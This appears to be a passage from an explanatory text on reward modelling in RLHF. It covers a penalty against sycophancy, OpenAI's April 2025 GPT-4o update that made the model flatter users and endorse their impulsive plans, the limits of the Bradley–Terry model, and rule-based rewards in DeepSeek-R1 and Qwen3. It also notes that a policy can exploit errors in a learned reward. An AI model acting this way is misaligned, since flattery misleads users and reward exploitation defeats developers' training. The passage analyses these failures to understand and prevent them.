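To counter sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is not larger than m₀. In the example with a 55% majority, this penalty is 0.2, equal to the reward gap. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and this smallest penalty only keeps sycophancy at the level of π_ref.

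### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it more flattering and more willing to endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought that each change may have contributed to the problem, and believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

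By this account, OpenAI changed the reward that training maximised, so even a policy that reached the new optimum would have behaved differently. The added signal also differs from the comparisons in the theory, because a thumbs-up rates a single response and comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that labels from a prompt's author produce more sycophancy than labels from someone else, because an author who holds a false belief tends to prefer answers that share it.

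The episode shows that a reward signal can push a deployed model towards flattery, but several faults would produce the same behaviour, and each would need a different fix.

| Possible fault | How it would produce flattery | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Users reward agreement even when it misleads them | Labels from people who check the facts |
| Wrong preference model | The fit distorts how strongly people prefer one answer to another | A more flexible preference model fitted to the same labels |
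| Narrow reward class | The reward model cannot recognise a false claim and relies on tone | A reward model that can represent the difference |
| Too little data | Flattering answers to unusual prompts get high scores by chance | More labels of the same kind |

To separate these faults, a developer would have to make one change at a time and retrain. Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once, so the return to normal behaviour does not show which change was responsible. The flattery does not show which fault was responsible either, because any of the four can raise the learned reward for agreeing answers. The relative weights of the reward signals could also have caused the flattery, even if each signal is accurate for what it measures.

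### Why developers keep the Bradley–Terry model

Defenders of the Bradley–Terry model usually argue that an approximation can be good enough. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a useful approximation that often works well. Halpern and colleagues say that methods based on a single reward have succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

The Arena votes are the best evidence for this defence. About 93% of the pairs that Bakshi and colleagues tested in the 2023–24 log are of unrelated models, and for these the log-odds add up almost perfectly, with a slope of 0.99. Statistical models that can represent cycles also predicted new votes no better than those that can't, though they should have done better if large cycles were common.

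This evidence is weaker for training than for leaderboards. A leaderboard averages over many prompts, so errors on individual prompts can cancel. A policy trained at a small β concentrates on the responses with the highest learned reward for each prompt, so a rare error in that reward can matter more than a good average fit.

Skywork-Reward-V2 acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive, but uses the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation and focuses on improving the labels. It keeps a pair if the original label agrees with both a "gold" reward model trained on human-checked data and either another reward model or language-model judges. It corrects or gives less weight to labels that create cycles and contradict the gold model. This can remove mistakes, but it also removes real preferences that a single reward cannot represent. A good Bradley–Terry fit to the filtered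 data is therefore not evidence that people's original choices followed the model.

The Bradley–Terry loss is still the standard way to train reward models on comparisons, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the most common objective. However, developers now use these reward models for only part of their training. When a program can check an answer, such as a mathematical result or code that has to pass tests, they can reward correctness directly, without a preference model.

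In 2025, two developers reported using reward models trained on preferences for only some kinds of request. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI used rules to reward correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic. For general requests, it used reward models trained on preferences. It avoided learned reward models in its first large-scale reasoning experiment because a policy can exploit their errors. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes three kinds of reward: rules, a language model that compares the answer with a reference answer, and, for requests with no reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences.

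Checkable rewards avoid both assumptions, but only if the check measures what the developer wants. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a checkable reward favours a false answer, the developer has specified the check wrongly, whereas a learned reward can favour one because annotators did. Programs can rarely check answers to requests for advice, explanation or a pleasant tone, so developers still rely largely on learned judgements of quality for these requests. Annotators are also most likely to disagree on them.
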